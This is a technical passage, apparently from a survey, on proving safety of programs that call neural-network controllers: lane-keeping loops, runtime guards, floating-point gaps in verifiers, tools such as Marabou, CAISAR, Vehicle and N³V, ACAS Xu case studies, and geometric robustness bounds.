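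If a state satisfies several of the assertions, y lies in all the corresponding sets. If P₁ and P₂ both held in some state but Y₁ and Y₂ had no element in common, a single image would lie in both regions and the network would have to produce two different outputs for it. This is impossible, so at least one premise must be false, usually because of a verifier bug or a mistake in the preimage calculation.

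In a state that satisfies none of the assertions, the proof may assume only that y is a legal output. For the two-pixel network this means +1 or −1, the only values the last line of its code can produce. A network that outputs a steering angle may have no such limit, so the program that calls it should clip the angle to a fixed range before using it. In program analysis, to "havoc" a variable means to let it take any value, and Christakis and colleagues describe this as the sound way to analyse a controller without looking inside its network.

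Regions with the same answer should be merged before the rule is applied. For example, three small balls were needed to cover the images for the 0.1 m offset. That offset satisfies the image premise for the union of the balls, but three separate implications, one for each ball, would give no information about it.

### A loop with an uncovered band

The two-pixel camera can now go into a control loop. The car moves 0.3 m against the network's answer on each pass, and a disturbance w, such as wind or a sloping road, shifts it by up to 0.1 m:

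```
repeat
  b := any value with |b| ≤ 0.05
  x := g(d, b)
  y := f(x)
  w := any value with |w| ≤ 0.1
  d := d − 0.3·y + w
```

Two certificates are enough. The first covers the ball of radius 0.39 around (0.9, 0.1) and guarantees the answer +1 for offsets from 0.3 to 2 m. The second covers the mirror-image ball around (0.1, 0.9) and guarantees −1 for offsets from −2 to −0.3 m. In the 0.6 m band between these ranges, y is known only to be +1 or −1.

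The assertion |d| ≤ 0.7 is still a loop invariant:

| Offset before the pass | Answer | Offset after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ≤ d ≤ 0.7 | +1 | from −0.1 to 0.5 |
| −0.3 < d < 0.3 | +1 or −1 | between −0.7 and 0.7 |
| −0.7 ≤ d ≤ −0.3 | −1 | from −0.5 to 0.1 |

Outside the band, the car ends the pass at most 0.5 m from the centre. Inside the band, the worst case is a car almost 0.3 m from the centre that steers the wrong way in the worst wind. It moves 0.4 m further out and ends the pass just under 0.7 m from the centre. The invariant holds even for a network that is wrong everywhere in the band, as long as it satisfies the two certificates. Without certificates, the proof fails because a wrong answer at 0.7 m could send the car to 1.1 m.

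The car can also start more than 0.7 m away. From any such point on the 4 m road, the certified answer brings it at least 0.2 m closer on each pass, so it gets within 0.7 m after at most seven passes and stays there.

The bound of 0.7 m is the band's half-width, 0.3 m, plus 0.4 m for one bad step. If every pixel also has noise of up to 0.02, the certificates hold only down to 0.4 m from the centre, and the bound rises to 0.8 m. The same reasoning applies to the first lane program that called the network, which moved the car by 0.35 m with no disturbance. These certificates cannot prove that the car ends a pass within 0.35 m of the centre, but they do prove that it stays within 0.7 m, since 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65.

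The position of a gap matters more than its size. The 60 cm gap in the middle did no harm, but a 10 cm gap at each edge would break the proof. Suppose the certificates covered only offsets between 0.3 and 0.6 m on each side. A car at 0.65 m might then steer outwards and reach 1.05 m, so |d| ≤ 0.7 would no longer be provable. Trying to prove a smaller bound would not help, because a car in the middle band can already reach almost 0.7 m.

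### Testing the image at run time

Another option is to let the program check each image before it trusts the network. Take the ball of radius 0.19 around (0.7, 0.3), with the certified answer +1, and its mirror image around (0.3, 0.7), with the answer −1. The guarded program replaces the call with

```
if x lies in either ball then y := f(x) else y := 0
```

where 0 means that the car steers straight ahead. This is the fallback.

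If the test passes for the first ball, the network's answer is +1. All we learn about the car is that its state lies in the existential preimage of the ball. The guard therefore needs a premise of its own:

> In every state that satisfies P and lies in Pre∃(R), the certified answer is safe.

If brightness is the only disturbance, the existential preimage of this ball is [0.05, 1.95]. Every offset in this range is positive, so +1 is the right answer and the premise holds. Some images from these states fall outside the ball, which is why the range could not be a precondition for an unguarded call. The guard sends those images to the fallback.

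Pixel noise of 0.02 widens the existential preimage to [−0.05, 2], which includes cars slightly right of the centre, for which +1 is the wrong answer. But +1 keeps the next offset within 0.7 m whenever d is between −0.3 and 0.9 m, so a car at −0.05 m can safely steer the wrong way once. The premise requires only a safe answer, and the surrounding program determines which answers are safe.

The fallback also needs a proof, because steering straight ahead is not safe everywhere: the wind can push a car from 0.7 to 0.8 m. Without pixel noise, the first ball contains every image from an offset between 0.3 and 1.7 m, and the mirror ball contains every image from an offset between −1.7 and −0.3 m. If a car starts within 0.7 m, the fallback can therefore run only when |d| < 0.3, and the car then ends the pass within 0.4 m. The guarded proof uses the existential preimage to justify the network's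 answers and the universal preimage to limit where the fallback runs.

The guard also makes |d| ≤ 0.4 an invariant of the loop with brightness changes only, whereas the unguarded proof could not go below 0.7 m. A car in that range follows the network only if it is at least 0.05 m from the centre and the network's answer is right, and it then ends within 0.35 m of the centre. On the fallback, it ends within 0.4 m.

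For a classifier, though, the certificate contributes little to this result. The classifier's answer is constant on each ball, so once the test has passed, the program could act as a lookup table of reference images, setting y to +1 without calling the network. The certificate is more useful when the network outputs a number, such as a steering angle, because the network can adjust that number within the certified range. In either case, the guard depends on the fidelity premise.

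A controller that knows its physical state can test the proposed action instead of the image. In one version of the benchmark that Christakis and colleagues use, a simulated vehicle moves across a grid, and the controller checks whether applying the network's chosen acceleration several more times would cause a crash. If so, the controller reverses the acceleration.

### From the verified network to the running one

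The call rule assumes that the f in the program is the same f that the verifier examined. Cordeiro and colleagues call any difference between them the implementation gap. Most of this gap arises because verification results usually apply to exact real arithmetic, whereas deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits.

Rounding errors can invalidate robustness certificates for ordinary networks as well as contrived ones. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched efficiently for inputs that refuted a complete verifier's robustness claims about a pretrained network. They also constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues published a method that exploits numerical errors in optimisation software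 to hide a backdoor from verifiers that rely on that software.

A verifier with more careful arithmetic can still be unsound for the deployed program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network's exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program might produce. The two differ because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms and on the precision. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Similarly, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Graphics processors add many terms in parallel, and the order may change from one run to the next.

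Szász and colleagues built neurons that compute sums of this kind and connected them to a classifier of handwritten digits, so that an unexpected result switches the classifier to wrong answers. One of these networks, sensitive only to the order of addition, had the following accuracy on test images:

| Images processed at once | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
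| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

PyTorch and Flux are software libraries for running networks. All eight cells use the same weights. On a GPU, processing ten images at a time instead of one turns an almost useless classifier into a good one.

They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration detected the backdoor in the network from the table, but all of them missed a backdoor triggered by a change of precision and another triggered by rarer orders of addition. The last backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments they tried, so missing it shows a flaw in the verifiers' proofs more than a failure in observed behaviour. All these networks were deliberately sabotaged, and an honestly trained network is unlikely to contain a neuron that adds 1 to 2⁵³. But a program proof still has to include an argument that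 rules out such a neuron, especially if the network came from someone else.

This problem has partial remedies. A certificate with a margin can tolerate some rounding error. In the ball of radius 0.19, the two-pixel network has h1 − h2 of at least 0.02, so a total error below 0.02 cannot change the answer, but someone must prove that the error on the actual machine stays below that bound. If the deployed program always adds in the same known order, Szász and colleagues show that interval propagation in that order, with the same precision and rounding rules, bounds its output. Networks that compute with integers avoid the ordering problem, but they need verifiers built for integers.

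File conversion is the next weak point. Verifiers read an ONNX file, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe the translation of a trained network into this format as largely manual and unverified. The format does not fix the order of operations, and its documentation defines convolution in one sentence with no mathematics. The software that runs the file may fuse layers or choose between several convolution algorithms. Steps outside the file, such as rescaling the camera image, can also change the result. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy between platforms once camera noise and image processing are included.

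The verifier may also contain bugs. *The CAISAR Platform* describes a test of several verifiers on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, in which the Python interface to the verifier Marabou reported a counterexample to a property that Marabou itself had proved. The paper suggests that rounding may explain the disagreement. A false counterexample only wastes time, because running the network on it exposes the error, but no such test exposes a false proof.

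Proof-producing verifiers address this by giving evidence for each "holds" verdict. For the two-pixel network, the evidence can be very short. In the ball of radius 0.19 the first hidden unit equals x1 − x2 and the second is zero, so an input with a wrong answer would have to satisfy

```
 x1        ≥  0.51
     − x2  ≥ −0.49
−x1  + x2  ≥  0
```

Adding the three lines gives 0 ≥ 0.02, which is impossible. In larger problems, the verifier has to find non-negative multipliers for the lines before adding them. The list of multipliers is called a Farkas witness, and a branch-and-bound proof needs one for each case. Finding the witnesses is hard, but a small separate program can check them with multiplication and addition.

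Marabou can produce such proofs. Its original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can itself make rounding errors. Cordeiro and colleagues also describe a slower checker that uses exact arithmetic. It is written in Imandra, a language in which programmers can prove their programs correct. With a verified checker, a program proof no longer depends on the verifier being correct. It still depends on the conversion and the deployed arithmetic, because the checked proof is about the ONNX file and real numbers.

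### What existing tools can prove

No tool described so far turns a camera model, a set of certificates and a control loop into a finished proof. CAISAR comes closest to ordinary program contracts. It builds on Why3, a platform for proving programs correct, and treats a network as a function without side effects. The user writes a function that calls the network, stating the precondition in a "requires" clause and the postcondition in an "ensures" clause.

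One ACAS Xu contract has the precondition that the intruder is slow and at least 55,947.691 feet away, and that the user's own aircraft is fast. Its postcondition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. The function it specifies rescales the physical values, calls the network and converts the score back. The contract is therefore a state-level triple, and CAISAR derives the network query from it by adding the rescaling to the network file.

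The extra operations slow the verifiers down. *The CAISAR Platform* reports that the verifier PyRAT proved six of ten ACAS Xu properties on rescaled inputs but only two on physical values before time ran out. Another verifier, nnenum, settled all ten on rescaled inputs and seven on physical values, and crashed on the other three because of a known bug in reading the file. CAISAR's published specification grammar has functions and conditionals but no loops or assignments. One pass of the lane loop could in principle be written as a function with |d| ≤ 0.7 in both clauses, but extending the result from one pass to all of them would have to be done elsewhere. The specification language Vehicle makes that extension possible by exporting its results to the proof assistant Agda.

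A camera image has no distances in it for a "requires" clause to mention. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, get around this with a second network, which they call a specification network. If q is a network trained to detect stop signs, they can write

> {true} y := f(x); z := q(x) {z = yes implies y = decelerate}.

Their tool checks such triples with a version of Marabou that they extended to handle several networks at once.

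This triple covers the images that q classifies as stop signs, which may not be the images that contain one. If q always answered "no", the triple would hold for every f. To use it in a proof about the road, we would need to know that q answers "yes" on every image a car near a stop sign can receive, which is the image premise applied to q. Xie and colleagues recommend training q on different data from f's, preferably with a different design, so that the two networks are less likely to share mistakes. This makes the triple better evidence, but the proof would still need the premise about q.

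Xie and colleagues experimented with very small networks, with at most 35 neurons per hidden layer. Across 2,200 tasks, the tool proved that a traffic-sign classifier agreed with a detector for each of ten signs. On the corresponding task for handwritten digits, it found counterexamples in every case but one, where it ran out of time. It also found counterexamples for all the other properties, which concerned the classifiers' confidence and the equivalence of two networks. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of these properties, and they attribute the traffic-sign proofs to the images' low resolution of 16 × 16 pixels.

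Christakis and colleagues handle the loop with an analyser that infers the assertions automatically by moving sets of values through the program. When it reaches a network call, it passes the set of possible inputs to a network analyser, which returns a set that contains every possible output. This is the call rule with the precondition computed instead of supplied. R is the set of inputs the program can produce at that point, so nobody has to choose a centre or a radius.

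The exchange can lose information. If the network can output only moves 1 and 7, an analyser that represents sets as single intervals has to include every move from 1 to 7, and some of the extra moves may cause a crash. Christakis and colleagues therefore used a representation that can store several intervals at once.

They tested the method on 26 variants of Racetrack, a grid benchmark whose controller has about 400 lines of C and calls a network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer. Some variants add noise by letting the program randomly ignore the network's choice. For well-trained networks with moderate noise, the analyser proved for the vast majority of starting cells that the vehicle would reach the goal without crashing. With more noise, it proved this for fewer cells. When the analysis allowed the network to return any value, the analyser could not prove that the vehicle avoids crashes.

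Each of these proofs covers one starting cell and at most 50 steps, and took between 11 and 19 minutes on average, depending on the map. An invariant such as |d| ≤ 0.7 covers a whole range of starts and any number of steps, but a person had to find it. If the vehicle moves continuously between decisions, the loop body also needs differential equations. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer use differential dynamic logic, a program logic that includes them. Racetrack needs neither differential equations nor a camera model. Its network receives the vehicle's position, velocity and distances to obstacles as numbers, and the only embedding is a conversion from integers to rescaled floating-point values.

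## Networks that take the physical state as input

When a network's inputs are measurements such as distances, speeds and angles, the observation map does little more than rescale the physical state. Inverting the map turns a box of network inputs into a box of physical states, so the verifier's precondition can serve directly as a precondition in the program proof. It is still hard to find a property of the network strong enough to keep the whole system safe.

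### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early prototype stored its advice in 45 neural networks. The program chooses a network according to the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The chosen network receives five measurements: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network returns a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the program selects the advisory with the lowest score.

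Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved several properties of these networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. One kind of property rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. In physical units, a standard version is:

```
precondition    the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away
                it lies within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
                its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (π is head-on)
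                our speed is at least 980 feet per second
                its speed is at least 960 feet per second
postcondition   "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

Aviation experts can check this specification without knowing anything about neural networks. No label premise is needed, because the postcondition itself describes acceptable advice.

Proving this property is far from proving that the aircraft avoid each other. At these speeds they cover the distance between them in less than a second, so a turn would hardly help. A network that answered "strong left" to every input would also satisfy the property. The property describes a single call to the network and does not relate the advice to the aircraft's later positions.

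### A car in a cross-wind

Daggitt and colleagues made that connection for a small example, adapted from a verification problem by Boyer, Green and Moore. A car drives along a straight road that extends 3 m on either side of the centre line. A cross-wind pushes it sideways, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor reports the car's offset from the centre with an error of at most 0.25 m. The controller receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, both in metres, and returns a change in sideways velocity. With p for the true offset, v for the velocity and w for the wind speed, the loop is

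```
repeat
  w := w + any shift between −1 and 1
  p := p + v + w
  y := x
  x := p + any error between −0.25 and 0.25
  v := v + controller(x, y)
```

All variables start at zero. The claim is that |p| ≤ 3 after every pass.

To see what the controller must do, let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be three successive positions. The car has just moved by p₁ − p₀. On the next pass it would move by the same amount again, except that the controller has changed its velocity and the wind may shift by some d. So

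```
p₂ = p₁ + (p₁ − p₀) + controller(x, y) + d
   = 2p₁ − p₀ + controller(x, y) + d
```

The controller cannot see p₁ and p₀. It sees x = p₁ + e₁ and y = p₀ + e₀, where e₁ and e₀ are the sensor errors. Substituting gives

```
p₂ = [2x − y + controller(x, y)]  −  2e₁ + e₀  +  d
```

The sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind shift at most 1. To keep |p₂| below 3, the bracket must therefore stay within 3 − 0.75 − 1 = 1.25. This is the property that Daggitt and colleagues require of the network:

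> if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The limit of 3.25 is the road's half-width plus the sensor error, so it covers every reading from a car that is still on the road.

A single loop invariant makes the argument work for any number of passes. One that suffices is

> |p| ≤ 3, |x − p| ≤ 0.25 and |p + v + w| < 2.

The sum p + v + w is where the car will be after the next pass if the wind does not change. If the wind shifts by at most 1, the new position stays below 3, and the network property then ensures that the new sum is below 2 again. The invariant holds at the start because all the values are zero. It does not limit v and w separately, so a wind speed of 100 is harmless if the car's own velocity is close to −100.

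By the same calculation, the proof needs β + 3η + ω ≤ 3, where β is the network's bound, η is the maximum sensor error and ω is the maximum wind shift. With the published numbers, the left side is exactly 3 m, so loosening one premise requires tightening another. Raising the maximum sensor error from 0.25 to 0.30 m would break the proof unless the network met a tighter bound of 1.10 over a slightly larger range of readings.

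### From metres to network inputs

The network sees readings rescaled by (x + 4)/8, which turns the limits of −3.25 and 3.25 m into 0.09375 and 0.90625. Write X0 and X1 for the rescaled readings and Y0 for the network's output, which needs no rescaling. Since x = 8·X0 − 4 and y = 8·X1 − 4, the expression 2x − y becomes 16·X0 − 8·X1 − 4. There are two ways to violate the property, one at each end of the allowed range. Daggitt and colleagues therefore need two queries, which are equivalent to these:

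```
both queries    0.09375 ≤ X0 ≤ 0.90625
                0.09375 ≤ X1 ≤ 0.90625
first query     16·X0 − 8·X1 + Y0 ≤ 2.75
second query    16·X0 − 8·X1 + Y0 ≥ 5.25
```

If neither query has a solution, the property holds for every pair of readings in the box.

The last two lines relate the output to the inputs, so a range for the output alone is not enough to check them. Over the whole box, 2x − y runs from −9.75 to 9.75, and a good network has to produce a similarly wide range of outputs to cancel it. An analyser that kept only those two intervals could not rule out a sum above 18, although the true sum never reaches 1.25. Daggitt and colleagues say they started with the verifier Marabou because it accepts constraints that mix inputs and outputs.

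### What Vehicle compiles and what Agda proves

A user of Vehicle writes the property once, in metres, together with the rescaling function. The compiler translates this text into a loss function for training, the pair of Marabou queries, and a file for the proof assistant Agda. The loss function measures how badly a network violates the property, and training with it makes the property more likely to hold but does not guarantee it. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres. The Agda file contains the property as a statement that other proofs can use.

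Marabou supplies the network lemma, Vehicle the embedding lemma and Agda the program lemma. The Agda proof is an induction over the sequence of wind shifts and sensor errors. It doesn't depend on the network's internals, because the Agda file declares the network as a function without defining it. Where the proof uses the network property, Agda calls Vehicle to check that Marabou has verified it. Vehicle looks up the stored result and compares the network file's current hash with the recorded one. If someone retrains the network, the hash changes and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has verified the new version.

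This arrangement let Daggitt and colleagues use a network of more than 20,000 nodes, whereas some recent proofs in the proof assistant Coq had handled networks of only 10 or 20 nodes. They admit that the size is "complete overkill". The formula y − 2x satisfies the property exactly, so one line of code could replace the network. The example is evidence that the tools work together, but only weak evidence about how large a network they could handle on a harder control task.

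Agda checks the induction but takes Vehicle's result about the network as an assumption. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that Vehicle's translations to loss functions and verifier queries are correct, but they have not proved this for the export to Agda. The proof also treats the network's arithmetic as exact.

Marabou also restricts specifications to linear constraints, and Vehicle rejects anything else with an error message. The cross-wind model satisfies this restriction because its velocities add up from one step to the next, but a model of a braking car would not, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

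### Control envelopes

Differential dynamic logic can be used to state and prove facts about braking cars. Its programs contain assignments, nondeterministic choices, loops, and differential equations for motion between decisions. Like the Hoare triple {P} α {Q}, the formula P → [α]Q means that if P holds, then Q holds after every run of the program α.

Proofs in this logic usually cover a control envelope rather than one particular controller. An envelope is a nondeterministic program that allows every action known to be safe. *CESAR* (2023) presents a method for computing envelopes automatically, using the example of a train that can accelerate or brake. The envelope always allows braking, but it allows accelerating only if the train is far enough from the end of its permitted track.

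*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses a deliberately simple car to explain how an envelope leads to a query on a network. The car must keep its position p above zero, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any v with p + T·v > 0. Until the next decision, the car stays between p and p + T·v. Both are positive, so p > 0 is a loop invariant.

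Now let a network f choose the velocity from the position. It is safe if its choice always lies within the envelope, at least in the states that the invariant allows:

> p > 0 implies p + T·f(p) > 0.

A verifier can search for a counterexample, a position p > 0 with p + T·f(p) ≤ 0. If none exists, the car stays safe for any number of decisions. This query involves only the network, because a separate proof that does not depend on the network's details covers the car's motion.

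Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, call this method VerSAILLE and prove that it works in general. An existing technique, ModelPlex, derives the controller monitor from a proved envelope. The monitor is a formula that holds when the envelope allows an action. The query is "invariant and not monitor". If a sound verifier shows that no input satisfies the query, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the loop with the network in it. The theorem covers networks with most common activation functions. Teuber and colleagues state it inside the logic by constructing a program that behaves exactly like the network, but nobody has to reason about that program by hand.

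This is the call rule, except that the set of safe outputs depends on the state instead of being a fixed set Y.

### Why the braking query is nonlinear

The main worked example in Teuber and colleagues is adaptive cruise control. A car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the speed at which the gap closes, and a the acceleration that the network chooses, which is negative when the car brakes. The strongest braking is B, and the controller runs at least every T seconds. (The paper uses the opposite sign for v.)

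Braking at full strength closes the gap by a further v²/(2B) before the speeds match. The invariant requires that much room:

> p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B).

An acceleration a is allowed if there will still be enough room at the next decision:

> p − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B).

A further condition covers the case in which the gap shrinks and then grows again between two decisions. Full braking is always allowed.

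With B = 100 and T = 0.1, the values in the experiments, take a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25. Full braking needs 3.125, so the state satisfies the invariant. If the network keeps its speed for one more period, the gap falls to 2.5 while the braking distance is still 3.125, and a crash is unavoidable. A sound proof must rule out that choice in this state, even though the crash comes later. (In metres and seconds, this car would brake at about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

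The query contains v² and the square of v + aT, which expands to include the products v·a and a². The acceleration a is the network's output, so the nonlinear terms involve both inputs and outputs. The query also nests "and" and "or" several levels deep to cover the different actions. Ordinary network verifiers instead take as input one box or polytope of inputs and a list of forbidden linear output regions.

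### How the verifier handles it

Teuber and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Mosaic and implemented it in the tool N³V. Mosaic reduces the nonlinear query to linear ones that an existing verifier can handle, then checks any counterexamples against the original formulas.

It first adds linear approximations of the nonlinear constraints. For example, v²/(2B) is at least 0 when v is between 0 and 50, and at least 12.5 when v is between 50 and 100. An approximation that coarse would include the state with a gap of 1 and a closing speed of 40, although braking would need a distance of 8. Including too many states is sound, because the verifier then has to prove more than necessary.

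Next, the algorithm divides the input space into non-overlapping pieces and writes one linear query for each. This avoids reanalysing the same inputs for every combination of output conditions. For one of the aircraft networks described below, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while plain expansion of the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion combinations.

A linear query may return a false counterexample, such as the state with the gap of 1. N³V detects these by using the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks. Each counterexample lies in a polytope of inputs in which no ReLU switches on or off, so the network reduces to one linear formula there. A general-purpose solver can substitute that formula into the original nonlinear constraints, which leaves only as many unknowns as the network has inputs. If the constraints have no solution in the polytope, N³V discards the polytope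 and continues. The method is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks with bounds on all inputs and outputs.

### What the case studies found

| System | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 4 layers of 64 ReLUs | unsafe | 87 seconds |
| Same network after further training | safe except at very small gaps | 124 seconds |
| Aircraft, previous advice "do not climb" | safe against level intruders | 21 minutes |
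| Aircraft, previous advice "do not descend" | safe against level intruders | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft, six other previous advisories | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |
| Airship in gusty wind | unsafe | 4.1 hours |

The first cruise-control network chose an unsafe action for about 3% of its inputs. Teuber and colleagues trained it further, starting some of the runs in the regions where N³V had found counterexamples. After two rounds, unsafe choices remained only for gaps of at most 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over. Six general-purpose solvers could not determine whether either version of the network was safe. NNV, a tool that simulates sets of states forward in time, took 711 seconds to prove safety for a single control period of 0.1 seconds, starting from 0.009% of the states.

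The aircraft networks come from a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Each has 270 ReLUs and selects one of nine advisories. The envelope comes from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues. Teuber and colleagues examined intruders in level flight, at height differences of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds away. In one counterexample, the network issues a climb advisory and then reverses it to a descent, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later.

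The two "safe" verdicts have conditions. They exclude the advisory "clear of conflict". When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for both networks. The proof for "do not climb" also needed the exact check of counterexamples, because the linear approximation alone could not rule them all out.

The airship example shows that tests can be misleading. The network controlled the airship for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The tests drew the gusts at random, and the dangerous sequences were so rare that none came up.

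### Whole regions and single data points

Each of these properties covers a whole region of states chosen for physical reasons, and none is a local robustness property. For the cross-wind car, the output must change substantially across the region. When both readings are 3.25, the network must return a value between −4.5 and −2, and when both are −3.25, a value between 2 and 4.5.

Enough local certificates could still prove the cross-wind property. Suppose the network computes y − 2x, and consider a ball that extends 0.2 m from its centre in each reading. Within the ball, 2x − y differs from its value at the centre by at most 0.6. If a certificate limits the change in the output to 0.6 as well, the sum of the output and 2x − y, which is zero at the centre, stays within 1.2 of zero, inside the required 1.25. A grid of 17 × 17 = 289 such balls covers the whole box.

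The same grid would need about 1.4 million balls for a network with five inputs, and more than any computer could handle for a camera image. The balls would also have to form a complete grid, but robustness benchmarks centre them on test data, which leaves gaps.

Proofs over whole regions take more computation per network than local proofs. Teuber and colleagues note that local verifiers sometimes handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but only on tiny fractions of the input space. The largest network they verified had 270 ReLUs. The cross-wind network was far larger, but it had only two inputs and the property to prove was linear.

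### The sensor and the brakes

A proof about the physical state also relies on the model of the car. Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a highway benchmark and found that the benchmark's simulator did not match its written specification. In the specification, the action "brake" slows the car. In the simulator's configuration, it lowered a target speed by 5, and a separate controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If a car was travelling at 10 with a target of 20, "brake" would lower the target to 15 and the car would speed up. A car controlled by a network that passed every query could therefore still have crashed in that simulator.

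They trained two new networks that control acceleration directly, and the verifier found both unsafe. They counted 538 crashes with the first network in the simulator's default environment.

The proof needs a separate premise about the sensor. The cruise-control proof assumes that the network reads the exact gap. Suppose the sensor reports 6 when the true gap is 5, again with a closing speed of 25. At a gap of 6, the specification allows the network to keep the current speed, because 3.5 will remain after one period and braking needs 3.125. But only 2.5 of the true gap remains, so the crash is unavoidable even though the network satisfied its specification on the input it received.

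The cross-wind proof avoids this by keeping the true offset and the reading as separate variables with a stated bound between them. The cruise-control query could do the same if it allowed every reading within the error bound and required an action that is safe for the true gap. In both cases the bound needs evidence, which for a distance sensor might come from calibration. The embedding gap returns if the car estimates its offset from camera images, because an error bound of 0.25 m is then a claim about every image the camera can produce on that road.

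## Certifying ranges of rotation, scale and camera angle

Turning a camera by one degree can change every pixel in its image, but a single number describes the turn. Rotation, scaling and camera movement are semantic perturbations, which are physically meaningful changes described by a few parameters. Verifiers can certify a network over a range of these parameters, for example every rotation of a photograph between −30° and 30°. Because the range is in degrees or metres, it looks much closer to a state-level assertion than a ball of pixel values does. But every certificate of this kind starts from one particular photograph, which limits the states it can cover.

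Let κ stand for the parameters and W(x0, κ) for the image that results from transforming the reference image x0. For a range of parameters B, the certificate is

> for every κ in B, f(W(x0, κ)) = f(x0).

### Rotations inside a pixel ball

Rotating an image 28 pixels wide by 5° moves a point at its edge, 14 pixels from the centre, by about 1.2 pixels. If a black area borders a white one there, at right angles to the movement, some pixel changes from black (0) to white (1). An ℓ∞ ball around the original image then needs a radius of 1 to contain the rotated one. A ball of that radius contains every possible image, so only a classifier that gives every image the same answer can be certified on it.

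A box with a separate interval for each pixel is smaller, because pixels far from any edge hardly change. But it lets the pixels vary independently, as the balls around the two-pixel camera's images did. Suppose two pixels on either side of a line have the values 0.5 + 0.3θ and 0.5 − 0.3θ as a rotation parameter θ runs from −1 to 1. Their sum is always 1, but the box also contains (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2), which no rotation produces. With 100 such pixels, the box has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, while the rotation traces a single curve through it.

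The remedy is to bound each pixel by functions of θ instead of by constants, the same approach that linear bound propagation uses inside a network. In this example, the bounds 0.5 + 0.3θ and 0.5 − 0.3θ are exact, and a verifier can add them to get 1.

### Linear bounds for each pixel

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a system that computes such bounds. To find the value of one pixel in a rotated image, a program rotates the pixel's coordinates backwards and looks up that point in the original. The point usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the four nearest ones. It can then multiply the result by a contrast factor and add a brightness shift. The pixel's value varies continuously with the angle, but its curve can have kinks where the lookup point moves to a different group of four pixels.

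Earlier work carried intervals through each of these operations and lost precision at every one. DeepG treats the whole calculation as one function of the parameters and encloses it between two linear functions:

1. It samples values of the parameters and computes the pixel exactly for each.
2. It fits a lower line that lies on or below all the sampled values and as close to them as possible on average. A linear programming solver finds this line, and an upper line in the same way.
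3. It computes a slope constant L, so that the gap between the curve and the line never changes by more than L per unit of the parameter.
4. It lowers the lower line, and raises the upper one, until L guarantees that the curve stays between them everywhere.

The first two steps alone can produce a false bound. In one example, the DeepG paper bounds the brightness of a pixel as a handwritten digit rotates through angles φ from 0 to 45°. Five samples gave the lower line 1.07 − 0.90φ, with φ in radians. At φ = 0 this line equals 1.07, but no pixel can be brighter than 1. The last two steps lowered it to 0.97 − 0.90φ. The corrected lines then go to an ordinary network verifier.

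### One pixel by hand

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 + 0.3θ² for θ between −1 and 1. It brightens from 0.5 at θ = 0 to 0.8 at both ends. With samples at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the horizontal line at 0.5 is a best lower fit (some tilted lines tie with it). The gap between the curve and this line is 0.3θ², which has slope 0.6θ, so L = 0.6.

Now cut the range into N equal subintervals. The program computes the gap at each midpoint. No other point of the subinterval is more than half its width away, so the gap there is at least the midpoint gap minus L times the half-width. The smallest result comes from the subintervals next to zero:

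```
N = 4     0.3 × 0.25²  −  0.6 × 0.25  =  0.019 − 0.150  =  −0.131
N = 20    0.3 × 0.05²  −  0.6 × 0.05  =  0.001 − 0.030  =  −0.029
```

The lower line therefore moves from 0.5 down to 0.369 with 4 subintervals and to 0.471 with 20. Here the shift is unnecessary because the curve never goes below 0.5, but the samples alone are not enough to prove that. With samples at ±0.3 and ±0.9 instead, the best horizontal line would be at 0.527, which is above the true value at θ = 0. With 20 subintervals, the shift would then be −0.056 and the final bound would again be 0.471.

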